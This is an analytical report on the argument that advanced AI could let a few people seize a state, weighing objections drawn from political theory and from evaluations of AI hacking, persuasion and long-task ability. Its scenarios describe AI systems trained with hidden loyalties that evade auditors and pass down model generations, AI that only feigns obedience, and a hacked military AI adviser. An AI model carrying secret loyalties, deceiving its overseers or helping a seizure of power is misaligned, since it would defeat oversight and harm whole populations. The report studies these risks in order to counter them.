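# Objections to the argument that AI could enable a coup

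## The argument that a few people could seize a state with AI

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group. It has always needed many more people to go along with it: soldiers who obey or at least stay in barracks, officials who carry out the new orders, and workers who turn up the next morning. Since 2025 several researchers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could end that dependence, and that a few people, or just one, could then take over a state, even an established democracy. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar that the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025, states this claim (the coup argument, for short) most fully.

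The coup argument concerns people who use AI to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the effects of very rapid AI progress, lists this separately from the danger that AI systems might seize power for themselves. Critics aimed many of their objections at AI takeover, or at predictions of human-level AI in general, so it takes care to tell which also apply to coups. A coup could itself lead to an AI takeover. Davidson and colleagues think a coup is possible whether or not developers learn to make AI pursue the goals they intend. Only an obvious failure to do so would be likely to deter plotters. If developers failed without noticing, someone might still attempt a coup with systems that only pretended to be obedient, and it might succeed until the systems took power from the plotters.

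### Kinds of coup

In a military coup, part of the armed forces seizes power abruptly and illegally. In an executive coup, also called a self-coup or autocoup, a sitting leader removes the checks on the office, often gradually. Davidson and colleagues treat the executive coup as an extreme form of democratic backsliding, in which a head of state weakens the courts, legislature and opposition from within the political system.

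Much of the statistical work on coups uses a dataset that Powell and Thyne introduced in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They count "illegal and overt attempts by the military or other elites within the state apparatus" to topple the head of the executive, and they call an attempt successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, which treats coups and autocoups separately, reports that the updated data contain 245 removals of leaders by coup between 1950 and 2024.

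This definition fits the coup argument badly. It excludes executive coups, because a president who dissolves the legislature does not topple the executive. It also excludes a seizure of power by the head of an AI company, who holds no post in the state, though company heads are among the people who most worry Davidson and colleagues. The dataset counts a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for a week, whereas the worst cases that Davidson and colleagues describe involve rule with no foreseeable end.

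### What AI would change

Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that even dictators rely on other people to staff armies, run governments and work in the economy. Any of these people may refuse, which keeps power somewhat spread out. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses the same reasoning, with the historical premise that mature democracies almost never have coups. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same, but an army of machines would not necessarily be loyal to those institutions.

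Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI systems that would surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence, and would control robots that could replace soldiers and manual labourers. To work out how many there could be, they take an estimate that the largest AI company will command about 10²³ computing operations per second by 2030, and divide it by estimates for the human brain, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. This gives between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level worker, provided that AI by then gets as much out of each operation as a brain does. The range is wide because the estimates for the brain are uncertain, and they favour the upper end. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person and worked around the clock would get through thirty eight-hour days of human thinking in one day.

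Abundant machine labour does not by itself favour plotters over anyone else. Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors that would give plotters an advantage.

One danger that Davidson and colleagues describe is AI that is openly loyal to the leader of an institution, which they call singular loyalty. In one of their short scenarios, tension with a rival power leads an army to hurriedly buy AI-controlled robots. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order. Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, and they expect close scrutiny of anything an army deploys. But because leaders have lawful authority, it is hard to specify in advance when AI should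 stop obeying them. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what the law requires, and an AI system with little knowledge of recent events is easier to fool than an officer who has lived through them.

Secret loyalty is different because the institution using the AI system wrongly believes that the system serves it. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to create such a system. Suppose the company has replaced most of its researchers with AI systems that answer to this executive, and he orders them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of systems. That generation then helps to design its successor and passes the loyalty on, until descendants of the original system operate weapons for the army. Each step after the first is easier, because the systems that might have noticed the tampering now assist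 with it. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this from a backdoor that makes a model misbehave on a few chosen inputs, because a secretly loyal system would adapt to serve the executive in unforeseen situations. They grant that inserting such a loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed would have been very hard in 2025, and that detection methods will improve. But they fear that outside auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to its models and training data.

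The remaining factor is exclusive access to the best systems. If everyone had them, people could keep one another in check. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading projects to shrink as training costs rise and perhaps as governments merge projects for security. They also expect a strong feedback effect once AI can do AI research. Davidson gives a 40% chance that, in the first four months after that research is fully automated, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. If that happened, a project four months ahead could end up a technological generation ahead. Access might also narrow within the winning project. Executives could restrict dangerous abilities on safety grounds while exempting themselves, and human researchers would have no reason to use the newest models once AI did the research.

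In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) also argue that a small group with AI systems that a company uses only internally could stage a coup without the many human conspirators needed in the past. If AI progress accelerated because of better software, the company would not need to buy many more chips, so outsiders might get no warning. Their fairly modest example assumes that algorithms now become three times as efficient each year. If AI researchers raised that to nine times, a company would make what is now a year's gains in six months (9 to the power of one half is 3).

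### Dr. Reeves and Project Prometheus

Davidson and colleagues combine the risk factors in a fictional scenario. In 2030 the US government launches Project Prometheus, which places all frontier AI development under one authority, and appoints Dr. Nathan Reeves to lead it. Once the project has an AI system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that Pentagon officials will weaponise his technology. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. Reeves orders this, and each generation of systems passes the loyalty to the next. Outside organisations test the systems rigorously but find nothing, because Prometheus is far ahead of every competitor. The armed forces then deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that are all loyal to Reeves. When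 the President tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state, and the generals cannot stop him.

Reeves does not start out wanting to rule. This fits a remark elsewhere in the Forethought report, where Davidson and colleagues find it most plausible that someone who ends up seizing power will at first have sought much less. Reeves is neither an officer nor a sitting leader, so his coup is neither military nor executive in the usual sense. The story ends at the declaration and does not cover whether governors, judges and tax collectors obey him the following week, or how a hostile foreign power responds.

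### The paths to power

The Reeves story is one of several routes to a coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. They divide these routes into two groups, and the novel group consists of coups that use military AI. A leader may command robots that developers have trained to obey him. An outsider may command robots that are secretly loyal to him. Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else may disable part of an automated army and take over the rest. Or a group may quickly and secretly build its own force. In their example of this last route, a company has automated its whole workforce with AI and built factories and general-purpose robots on a huge scale. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders his robots to make an army of tiny drones and uses it against key officials. In all of these cases, an attacker might not need most of a country's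 forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

The second group consists of conventional coups and backsliding aided by AI. In the executive version, a head of state centralises AI development and keeps the best systems for himself. He wins landslide elections with finely tuned messages, monitors the population, sues opponents selectively, and stages a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power to claim emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature. In the military version, most of the armed forces rely on the same AI adviser. A few officers hack it so that it tells everyone else the coup already has broad support and is practically over.

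AI could also make coups more likely without anyone planning it. Davidson and colleagues mention turmoil from lost jobs, and governments that rely on taxes from AI companies and so lose an economic reason to keep citizens prosperous, as some oil states have. Cheap AI labour would also let leaders use legal powers that they now lack the staff to exercise. Davidson and colleagues set aside three other routes without assessing them: a company that outgrows the state's economy, persuasion so strong that people hand over the government, and a deliberately released AI that seizes power and then gives it to its sponsor.

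### The six premises

The numbered list below separates the argument's assumptions, to make it easier to see which assumption each objection applies to. The list is this report's own, and Davidson and colleagues do not divide their case this way.

1. The capability premise: AI will surpass top human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power.
2. The concentration premise: a few people will have those abilities while their opponents do not.
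3. The loyalty premise: the AI systems will obey those few people, openly or secretly, even against the law.
4. The deployment premise: armies and governments will put such systems to use, or a private group will build a force of its own.
5. The substitution premise: AI can replace the people whose refusal would otherwise stop a coup.
6. The durability premise: once in power, the group can hold it against resistance at home and abroad.

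The paths lean on these premises unevenly.

| Path | Capability | Concentration | Loyalty | Deployment | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots openly loyal to a leader | Robots that fight without soldiers | Helpful, not essential | Open | In the army | Soldiers |
| Secretly loyal robots | The same, with loyalties that survive testing | Very helpful, to defeat auditors | Secret | In the army | Soldiers |
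| Hacking of military robots | Far superior hacking | Essential | Plotter's own AI at first, then the hacked robots | In the army | Soldiers |
| Secret build-out of a force | Weapons design and automated factories | Essential | Builder's own AI | None by the state beforehand | Soldiers, engineers, factory workers |
| Executive coup helped by AI | Strategy, persuasion, law, surveillance | Essential in the scenario above | Leader's own AI | In government; no military robots | Some officials |
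| Military coup through a hacked adviser | Far superior hacking | Essential | Plotters' own AI, then the adviser | Advice systems in the army | Hardly any |

A general who refuses ever to deploy autonomous weapons would block coups that use the state's own robots, but not a secret build-out or an executive coup that relies on propaganda and lawsuits. Exclusive access to AI can therefore matter even without prior military deployment. The case of the hacked adviser is also unusual because the human soldiers are still in place and able to refuse orders, and the plotters only need them to believe that refusing is pointless.

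The table has no column for durability because it affects every path in the same way. A group could seize the capital and still fail to keep control of the country. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective, and that the new ruler could later replace even the supporters who helped him. They add that if the coup took place in the country that leads in AI, the coup's leaders might come to dominate other states. They concede that if the new rulers held only one state, outside powers could prevent them from making their control permanent.

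### The limits the authors set

In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues wrote that all three risk factors depend on AI far more advanced than the systems available then. They thought it plausible that AI would surpass human experts within five or ten years, but noted broad disagreement about this. They mostly discussed what AI could make feasible, and made no claim about how many people would want to seize power this way. Their scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts.

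Still, Davidson and colleagues claim more than that a coup is possible. They call the risk of extreme harm "significant" if nobody intervenes, and they want preventing it to be a top priority for anyone who defends democracy. A critic may fairly ask for more than a coherent story to support that. They also believe that countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them begins at once. Developers would train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, audit it for secret loyalties, and share its strongest abilities with several independent groups. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power. They reply that some would take more than one person to remove, and that leaders may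 never think of seizing power if they have no clear opportunity.

### Two kinds of objection

Someone who raises a premise objection accepts the form of the coup argument but denies one of its premises. 80,000 Hours raises one against its own case when it says that a runaway acceleration of AI research might never come, or might end quickly and let the laggards catch up. Either outcome would make the concentration premise much weaker, though the table shows that a leader with openly loyal robots could seize power even if that premise were false. The importance of a premise objection therefore depends on which path to a coup it blocks, as well as on whether it is true.

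A framework objection holds that the argument addresses the wrong question, or that making it does harm, whether or not its premises are true. 80,000 Hours comes close to this objection when it warns that badly executed plans to prevent the concentration of power could backfire, and advises most people for now to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly. A critic could go further and accept all six premises while holding that warning about coups does more harm than good. Better evidence about robots or armies would not answer that objection, because it concerns what happens when people hear the warning and act on it.

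## Why rulers need consent, and whether machines change that

Several political theorists have held that a ruler's power consists of other people's obedience and ends when they stop obeying. If so, neither intelligence nor weaponry makes anyone powerful by itself, and millions of people can still ignore someone who has a data centre full of brilliant machines. This objection challenges the substitution premise. Most of these theorists wrote long before computers, so applying their views to AI takes some care.

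### What a tyrant needs

La Boétie, a French judge, made an early version of the argument that rulers need consent in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote in about 1552 and never published. He asked how one man could dominate a million people. He thought cowardice could not explain it, because no people are so cowardly that a million of them would fear one man. He argued that the people themselves kept the tyrant in power. He told them they did not need to overthrow the tyrant, who would fall like a statue without its base if they stopped supporting him.

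La Boétie also argued that a tyrant depends for protection on people who would lose something if he fell, not on sentries and weapons. In his account, five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit from those six, six thousand profit from the six hundred, and so on down through the country.

Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. He applied this even to despots. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". Hume divided opinion into the belief that a government is advantageous and the belief that it has a right to rule. The second belief is close to what political scientists now call legitimacy.

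For both writers, consent means cooperation, which people may give out of habit, greed or fear without approving of their ruler. In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume criticised philosophers who thought that people owe allegiance only because they have promised it. A critic who replies to the coup argument that the public would never accept a ruler backed by machines therefore assumes that a tyrant needs more than La Boétie or Hume thought. Hume's sultan can treat almost everyone as cattle provided that his guards stay loyal. Hume disagrees with Davidson and colleagues about whether the number of helpers a ruler needs could fall from a few thousand to none. His premise that many people can overpower a few is a fact about human bodies, and it would no longer be true if the few had a large enough army of machines.

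The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the same view into a theory of resistance. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) he listed six sources of political power: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, intangible factors such as habits of obedience, material resources, and sanctions (the ability to punish). He argued that rulers draw all six from people who cooperate, so organised non-cooperation can cut off these sources. AI could plausibly supply labour, skill and punishment, and in time most material goods. But authority and the habit of obedience exist only in the minds of subjects, so a ruler would have to win them or manage without them.

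### Arendt on power and violence

In *On Violence*, the philosopher Hannah Arendt (1970) distinguished power from violence. She defined power as the human ability to act in concert. It belongs to a group and lasts only while the group holds together, so a person "in power" is someone whom a group has empowered to act in its name. Violence relies on implements that multiply their holder's strength, so up to a point it can work without many people. An armed robber gets instant obedience, but not a group that will act with him. Arendt concluded that violence can destroy power but never create it.

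Arendt's main evidence was revolution. Since the start of the twentieth century, theorists had predicted that modern weapons would make revolutions much less likely to succeed, and seventy years of revolutions had contradicted them. Arendt explained that governments had always been so much better armed than their citizens that further improvements hardly mattered. Their advantage lasts only as long as soldiers and police are willing to use the weapons. In the Hungarian revolution, the government lost this advantage within hours as the arms changed hands. During the French student revolt of 1968, President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see his generals and won their support by making concessions. Arendt remarked that he would never have had to leave Paris if commands had been enough.

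These cases are evidence against the idea that better weapons free a ruler from depending on his soldiers. But they all involve weapons that people operate. When a tank crew changes sides, the government loses the tank. The government could also lose control of a tank without a crew, because someone might hack it or its makers might have trained it to refuse certain orders, but there would be no soldiers inside to sympathize with the crowd in front of it.

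### Her exception for robot soldiers

Arendt wrote that no government has ever rested on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers, and slaveholders, who were always outnumbered by their slaves, relied on organised solidarity with one another. The one exception she allowed was robot soldiers, which would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a push button destroy anyone he liked. She thought only this could end the advantage of power over violence.

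Arendt, whom a critic might most naturally quote against the coup argument, grants its central step. The substitution premise is compatible with everything that La Boétie, Hume and Arendt said about past rulers. Its claim is only that this need not hold for future ones. Berkowitz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, applied Arendt's passage to AI, which he thinks would greatly help authoritarian regimes that rely on violence instead of power. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Weakening of Power Through Violence*, Arendt's point was that only perfectly obedient robot soldiers could free rulers from their dependence on citizens. Perfect obedience would be hard to achieve, and if the robots might refuse an illegal order or a rival could take them over, the ruler would still depend on whoever trained and secured them. Arendt's exception therefore needs the loyalty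 premise as well as capable machines.

It is less clear how much she conceded about governing. The man with the button can kill anyone he likes, but by Arendt's definitions he has only violence and no power. Her account of Stalin's rule suggests that he would paralyse his own country if he turned terror on his supporters. She argued that terror of this kind has that effect, and she thought Stalin's officials relaxed it after his death because they had realised this. But Stalin's terror was paralysing because the frightened people also did the work. If machines ran the factories and ministries as well as the army, a ruler could terrorise the population with much less harm to himself. This second obstacle therefore also disappears if AI replaces enough people, though it would have to replace far more than soldiers.

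Arendt's writing is poor evidence on whether any of this will happen. She took the idea from the engineer M. W. Thring, who predicted in 1968 that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years". She had already repeated his forecast in *Reflections on Violence* (1969), the magazine version of her essay. More than half a century later, armies still consist mostly of people. In the book she also complained about strategists who put forward a hypothesis, treat it as a fact a few paragraphs later, and deduce further "non-facts" from it. A few pages after that complaint, she did something similar herself by listing Thring's forecast among the things that "we know". A sceptic could make the same complaint about anyone who moves too quickly from the story of Dr. Reeves to a claim about what is likely.

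### Security forces without people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about the present. The paper is about a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, which requires no plot. But its discussion of security forces applies directly to coups.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that police, intelligence services and armies keep a government tied to human interests in two ways, and that automation weakens both. They can overthrow a government, or stand aside while others do, if it antagonises them too much or badly harms the part of the population they come from. They can also refuse particular orders, as whole organisations or as individuals.

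The first of these checks also makes coups possible, because officers who can overthrow a cruel government can overthrow a decent one too. A machine army would reduce the threat to a government from its own officers but increase the threat from whoever controls the machines. Automation could make ordinary military coups rarer while opening the routes to a coup that Davidson and colleagues describe.

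States depend on people for much more than fighting. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even keeping order and collecting taxes rely on widespread voluntary compliance, and that officials use their own judgement when they apply the law. They cite rentier states, such as those that live on oil, as a partial precedent for losing this dependence. Those governments still spend part of their revenue on keeping elites and the military loyal, which suggests that oil can free a ruler from relying on taxpayers but not from paying soldiers. There is no historical evidence yet that a ruler can replace the soldiers as well.

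Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, applies the reasoning to whole social classes. Owners of capital have always needed workers, and states have needed large populations to be militarily strong. Capable AI and humanoid robots would remove both needs, giving elites an incentive to undo reforms such as public education. Carvalho, an economist, presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to deserve study. He compares it with the fate of the samurai, expert swordsmen who lost their place in society once conscripted peasants had modern rifles and artillery. Their fate shows that a group can lose its hold over a state when its skills become obsolete. But Japan's rulers still needed peasants to fire the rifles, while a ruler with robots might not need human fighters.

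### From ability to power

A critic can accept all this about robot armies and still doubt that capable AI would give anyone such an army. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capabilities from its power to affect the world. They expect capabilities to keep growing but deny that power must grow with them, because people can decide what a system may control. They would rather stop capable systems from acquiring power than rely on making very powerful systems benign. They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly.

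Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between ability and power was made about people losing control of AI, and it is a weaker objection to the coup argument. A president or a company head already has an office, a budget and the right to give orders, all of which an AI system trying to rule would lack at the start. Such a person needs AI to add ability to a position that already carries power, so the step that Narayanan and Kapoor want to block is partly complete before the plot begins. The distinction is a stronger objection when the plotter is an outsider, who would have to persuade an army to hand over its weapons or else build some.

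*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems already function as centres of power, since they screen job applicants, determine loan approvals and execute trades with little human involvement. But employers and banks handed these decisions to the systems, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to acquire power.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes "power-to", the capacity to do a wide range of things, from "power-over", the ability to make other people do what they otherwise would not. One person's power-to can grow without anyone else losing power. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients can do more as well. But when someone gains illegitimate power-over, someone else always loses. It would therefore be a fallacy to conclude that people must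 lose power just because AI gains power-to, and the argument needs a further step connecting the two.

Bales considers AI systems that seize power for themselves and explicitly sets aside people who use AI to do so, but the fallacy is also worth avoiding in arguments about coups. Skill at strategy, hacking and weapons design is power-to, which doesn't by itself give anyone the power-over that ruling a country involves. Davidson and colleagues avoid the fallacy by adding a further step, robots that obey the plotters. Their argument therefore depends on the deployment and loyalty premises as much as on AI's abilities.

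Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. This conclusion applies only partly to coups. Anyone arguing that AI could take over has to show that AI systems would have vast, long-term goals and would seek power to achieve them, whereas we already know that some people want to rule. A coup also takes much less than the disempowerment of humanity. In one of the Forethought report's routes to a coup, officers hack the army's AI adviser and replace hardly anyone with AI. But a ruler who wanted to do without human helpers entirely would need something close to the extreme AI that Bales finds speculative.

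Two more of Bales's points change when the would-be ruler is human. Bales suggests that an AI system would have reason to dominate people only if its abilities fell within a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to overpower them but weak enough to gain from their labour or fear their resistance. A human ruler may want subjects for their own sake, and would then have reason to dominate them however strong his AI was. Bales also notes that trade can be a better option than force, especially when the other side can retaliate with AI of its own. Plotters whose AI was only somewhat better than everyone else's might likewise find it easier to buy off a general than to fight him. But each such bargain adds a helper who can later change his mind, so the plotters would begin to depend again on a chain of supporters like the one La Boétie described.

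### An invented regime with ten functions

There is a wide middle ground between a ruler who needs thousands of helpers and one who needs none. To see how consent might work there, suppose a regime needs ten functions to survive: fighting, policing, surveillance, tax collection, payments, broadcasting, food distribution, record-keeping, repair of the electricity grid, and courts. AI systems and robots perform the first eight, but people still repair the grid and sit as judges.

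A ruler who has automated eight of ten functions still depends on the people who perform the other two. If the regime collapses whenever any one function stops, the engineers alone can bring it down. Yet automation has helped him a great deal. Suppose that for each function in human hands, there is a 90% chance that enough people go along with the coup, and that each group decides independently. The chance that every group goes along is about 35% with all ten functions in human hands and 81% with two. If the eight automated functions share one underlying model, and there is a 5% chance that it refuses or fails, the 81% falls to about 77%. Real groups would not decide independently, since people watch what others do before they commit themselves, so these numbers illustrate only the direction of the effect.

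Whether the engineers have a veto depends on how many of them the ruler needs and how soon. Suppose there are 20,000 engineers, and 4,000 could keep the essential lines running. A strike then fails unless more than 16,000 join it. Suppose also that the grid can run for sixty days without repairs. If robots would take ninety days to learn the job, the ruler faces a month without electricity and has to bargain. If they would take thirty, he can wait. He can also prepare by storing spare parts and training the robots before he acts. And if barracks and data centres have their own generators, a blackout will hurt the strikers' neighbours long before it hurts the army.

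The ruler could also try coercion, which is easier now that machines do the policing. A robot guard can march an engineer to the control room, but forced labour is only useful if someone can check it. An engineer might quietly set a safety switch to trip at the wrong moment. An AI system that understood the grid well enough to catch this could probably direct the repairs itself, and the ruler would then need the engineers only for manual work. Skilled workers are therefore hardest to coerce while AI still understands their work less well than they do.

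The judges are in a different position, because the electricity stays on when they refuse to cooperate. The ruler can replace them or ignore the courts, so their refusal hurts him only if others act on it. Soldiers might once have done so, but the hypothetical regime's army is made up of robots, and much depends on what their developers trained them to do. A few judges could stop that army if the robots follow the law and treat the courts as the authority on what the law is, but not if the robots treat the ruler's word as final.

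Automation may also give new people the power to refuse. Carvalho suggests that AI companies could one day impose the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country access to critical applications. If one company supplied the systems behind the eight automated functions, its chief executive would have a stronger veto than the engineers and the judges together. The president would then depend on one person instead of many. That would be a serious obstacle to a coup by the president, unless the chief executive was in on the plot, but no obstacle to a coup by the chief executive.

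### Seizing a state and governing it

Rulers need consent from different people at different times. To seize a state, plotters need enough of the right people to help or stay out of the way for a few days. They may not need anyone to believe in their right to rule, as long as the people who could stop them think resistance is hopeless or find out too late. The worst-case coups in the Forethought report would succeed at this stage without legitimacy. In an executive coup, by contrast, an elected leader starts with a right to command that most people accept.

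Governing lasts longer than seizing power and takes more cooperation. Arendt observed that even a foreign conqueror with overwhelming force immediately looks for local collaborators to form a government. She cited the Soviet tanks that faced unarmed Czechoslovaks in 1968 as an example of violence confronting power, and thought domination in such a case was difficult but possible. She also distinguished legitimacy, which appeals to how a political community began, from justification, which appeals to a future goal. Violence can be justified but not legitimate, and the justification becomes less plausible as the goal recedes. Dr. Reeves could justify surrounding the White House by pointing to the war he prevented, but that would hardly justify keeping him in charge ten years later.

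However, a ruler who lacks legitimacy at first might gain it later. La Boétie wrote that people submit at first because they are forced to, but later generations obey willingly because they have never known anything else. If a ruler's machines could hold the country for thirty years, people might eventually obey him without being forced.

How much cooperation he would need in the meantime depends on what he wants from the population. A ruler who wants inventions, taxes and volunteers for the army needs a great deal, but if AI provides all of these, he may only need people not to interfere. Bales distinguishes "incapacitation", in which people lose the ability to build a decent life, from "disenfranchisement", in which they lose their influence over where civilisation is going. He applies the second term to humanity as a whole, but a coup could do something similar to one nation. Citizens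 might lose only their say in how the country is run and keep their homes and incomes, and people with comfortable lives have less reason to risk them by resisting.

Other governments can also withhold recognition, which allows a government to sign treaties, borrow, and claim the state's money abroad. After the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, the United States froze about seven billion dollars of the Afghan central bank's reserves, and no country formally recognised the new government until Russia did in July 2025. The Taliban stayed in power throughout, so refusing recognition evidently makes a regime poorer without removing it, at least when the regime has loyal fighters and modest needs.

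A regime that ran on AI would have greater needs, because its data centres would require advanced chips. These come from a few companies, many of them abroad, whose governments could forbid the sales. The ruler's robots could arrest a striking engineer at home but could not force a foreign factory to deliver. He could get round this the same way he got round the engineers, by stockpiling enough chips to last until he could make his own.

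## What tests show about AI's abilities, obedience and availability

A ruler can do without soldiers, officials or engineers only if AI can do their work. When Davidson and colleagues published the coup argument in April 2025, they and their critics relied mostly on forecasts of whether it could. By the end of 2026, researchers had measured several of the skills involved, and one leading company had lost track of what hundreds of its own AI systems were doing. All of this evidence is indirect, because nobody has tested whether AI could help someone seize a state.

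### Hacking a simulated company

Two of the routes to a coup described in the Forethought report require hacking skills far beyond anyone else's. Hacking is one of the easier skills to test, because an attempted break-in either works or fails.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, built a simulated corporate network named The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all the steps in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second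 simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which the April version had failed to do.

Both simulations were easier than a real attack in ways that matter to a coup. The model had access to the network from the start, no defenders tried to detect or remove it, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, but could not say how it would perform against good defences. An army that depended on robots would have strong reason to defend them well.

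The missing alarms may be the most important difference. Suppose a plotter has to take over five separate military networks at once, and his AI has a 60% chance of breaking into each, the newer model's success rate on The Last Ones. If a single failure gives him away, his chance of taking all five is about 8%. If nobody notices failures and he can try each network three times, the chance rises to about 72%. The simulations resembled the second situation. Both figures depend on the break-ins being independent, which they would not be if all five networks ran the same faulty software, because one discovery could then open all of them. That is a good reason for armies to buy from several suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend.

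Nobody has reported a test of AI against active defenders, so critics who rely on the absence of defenders have no reported failure to cite. AISI is preparing simulations with active defences, and its simpler tests have become too easy. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long an expert would take, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks can't show the limit of its ability. In the simulated networks, its performance was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on computing, and a plotter inside an AI company could set a much higher limit.

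### Persuading strangers

In the executive coup that Davidson and colleagues describe, a head of state first wins landslide elections with finely tuned messages. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI and people change political opinions in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. Relative to the comparison group, AI moved opinion by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3 and professional canvassers by 6.9.

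AI's advantage came largely from producing more text in less time. It replied within a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

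In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and AI by about 21p. But the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance, but not this follow-up.

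The experiments leave out most of what makes politics difficult. Each conversation presented only one side, but in an election the opposition would answer, probably with its own AI. Participants were paid for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, while a campaign would first have to persuade people to give it that much attention. Giving away 21p is also much easier than joining a coup, which could get an officer killed.

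The fading of persuasion matters less for a coup than for a lasting change in public opinion. A president who needs only one election victory or one week of confusion doesn't need people to stay persuaded for months, but he does need to reach them at the right moment. The officers with a hacked AI adviser would be easier to reach than voters, because they already consult it and would not know that anyone was trying to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test that kind of influence.

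### Long tasks and judgement

In preparing a coup, each step depends on the last. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, has the best-known measure of how well AI does long tasks. It times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs AI on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates AI's chance of success to the time people needed. A model's "time horizon" is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. Since May 2026, when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

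An AI with a time horizon of 16 hours can't necessarily do every job that takes a person two working days. METR gives its tasks clear instructions and scores them automatically, and it compares AI with people who are new to the project. Most real jobs also involve dealing with other people. A 50% success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A plotter who could rehearse would soon learn which tasks to give it, but he can't rehearse a coup the way a programmer can rerun code.

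Progress on this measure is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A sceptic can fairly discount some of the early growth for this reason, but the more recent growth, from hours to many hours, is in the range where longer tasks are harder.

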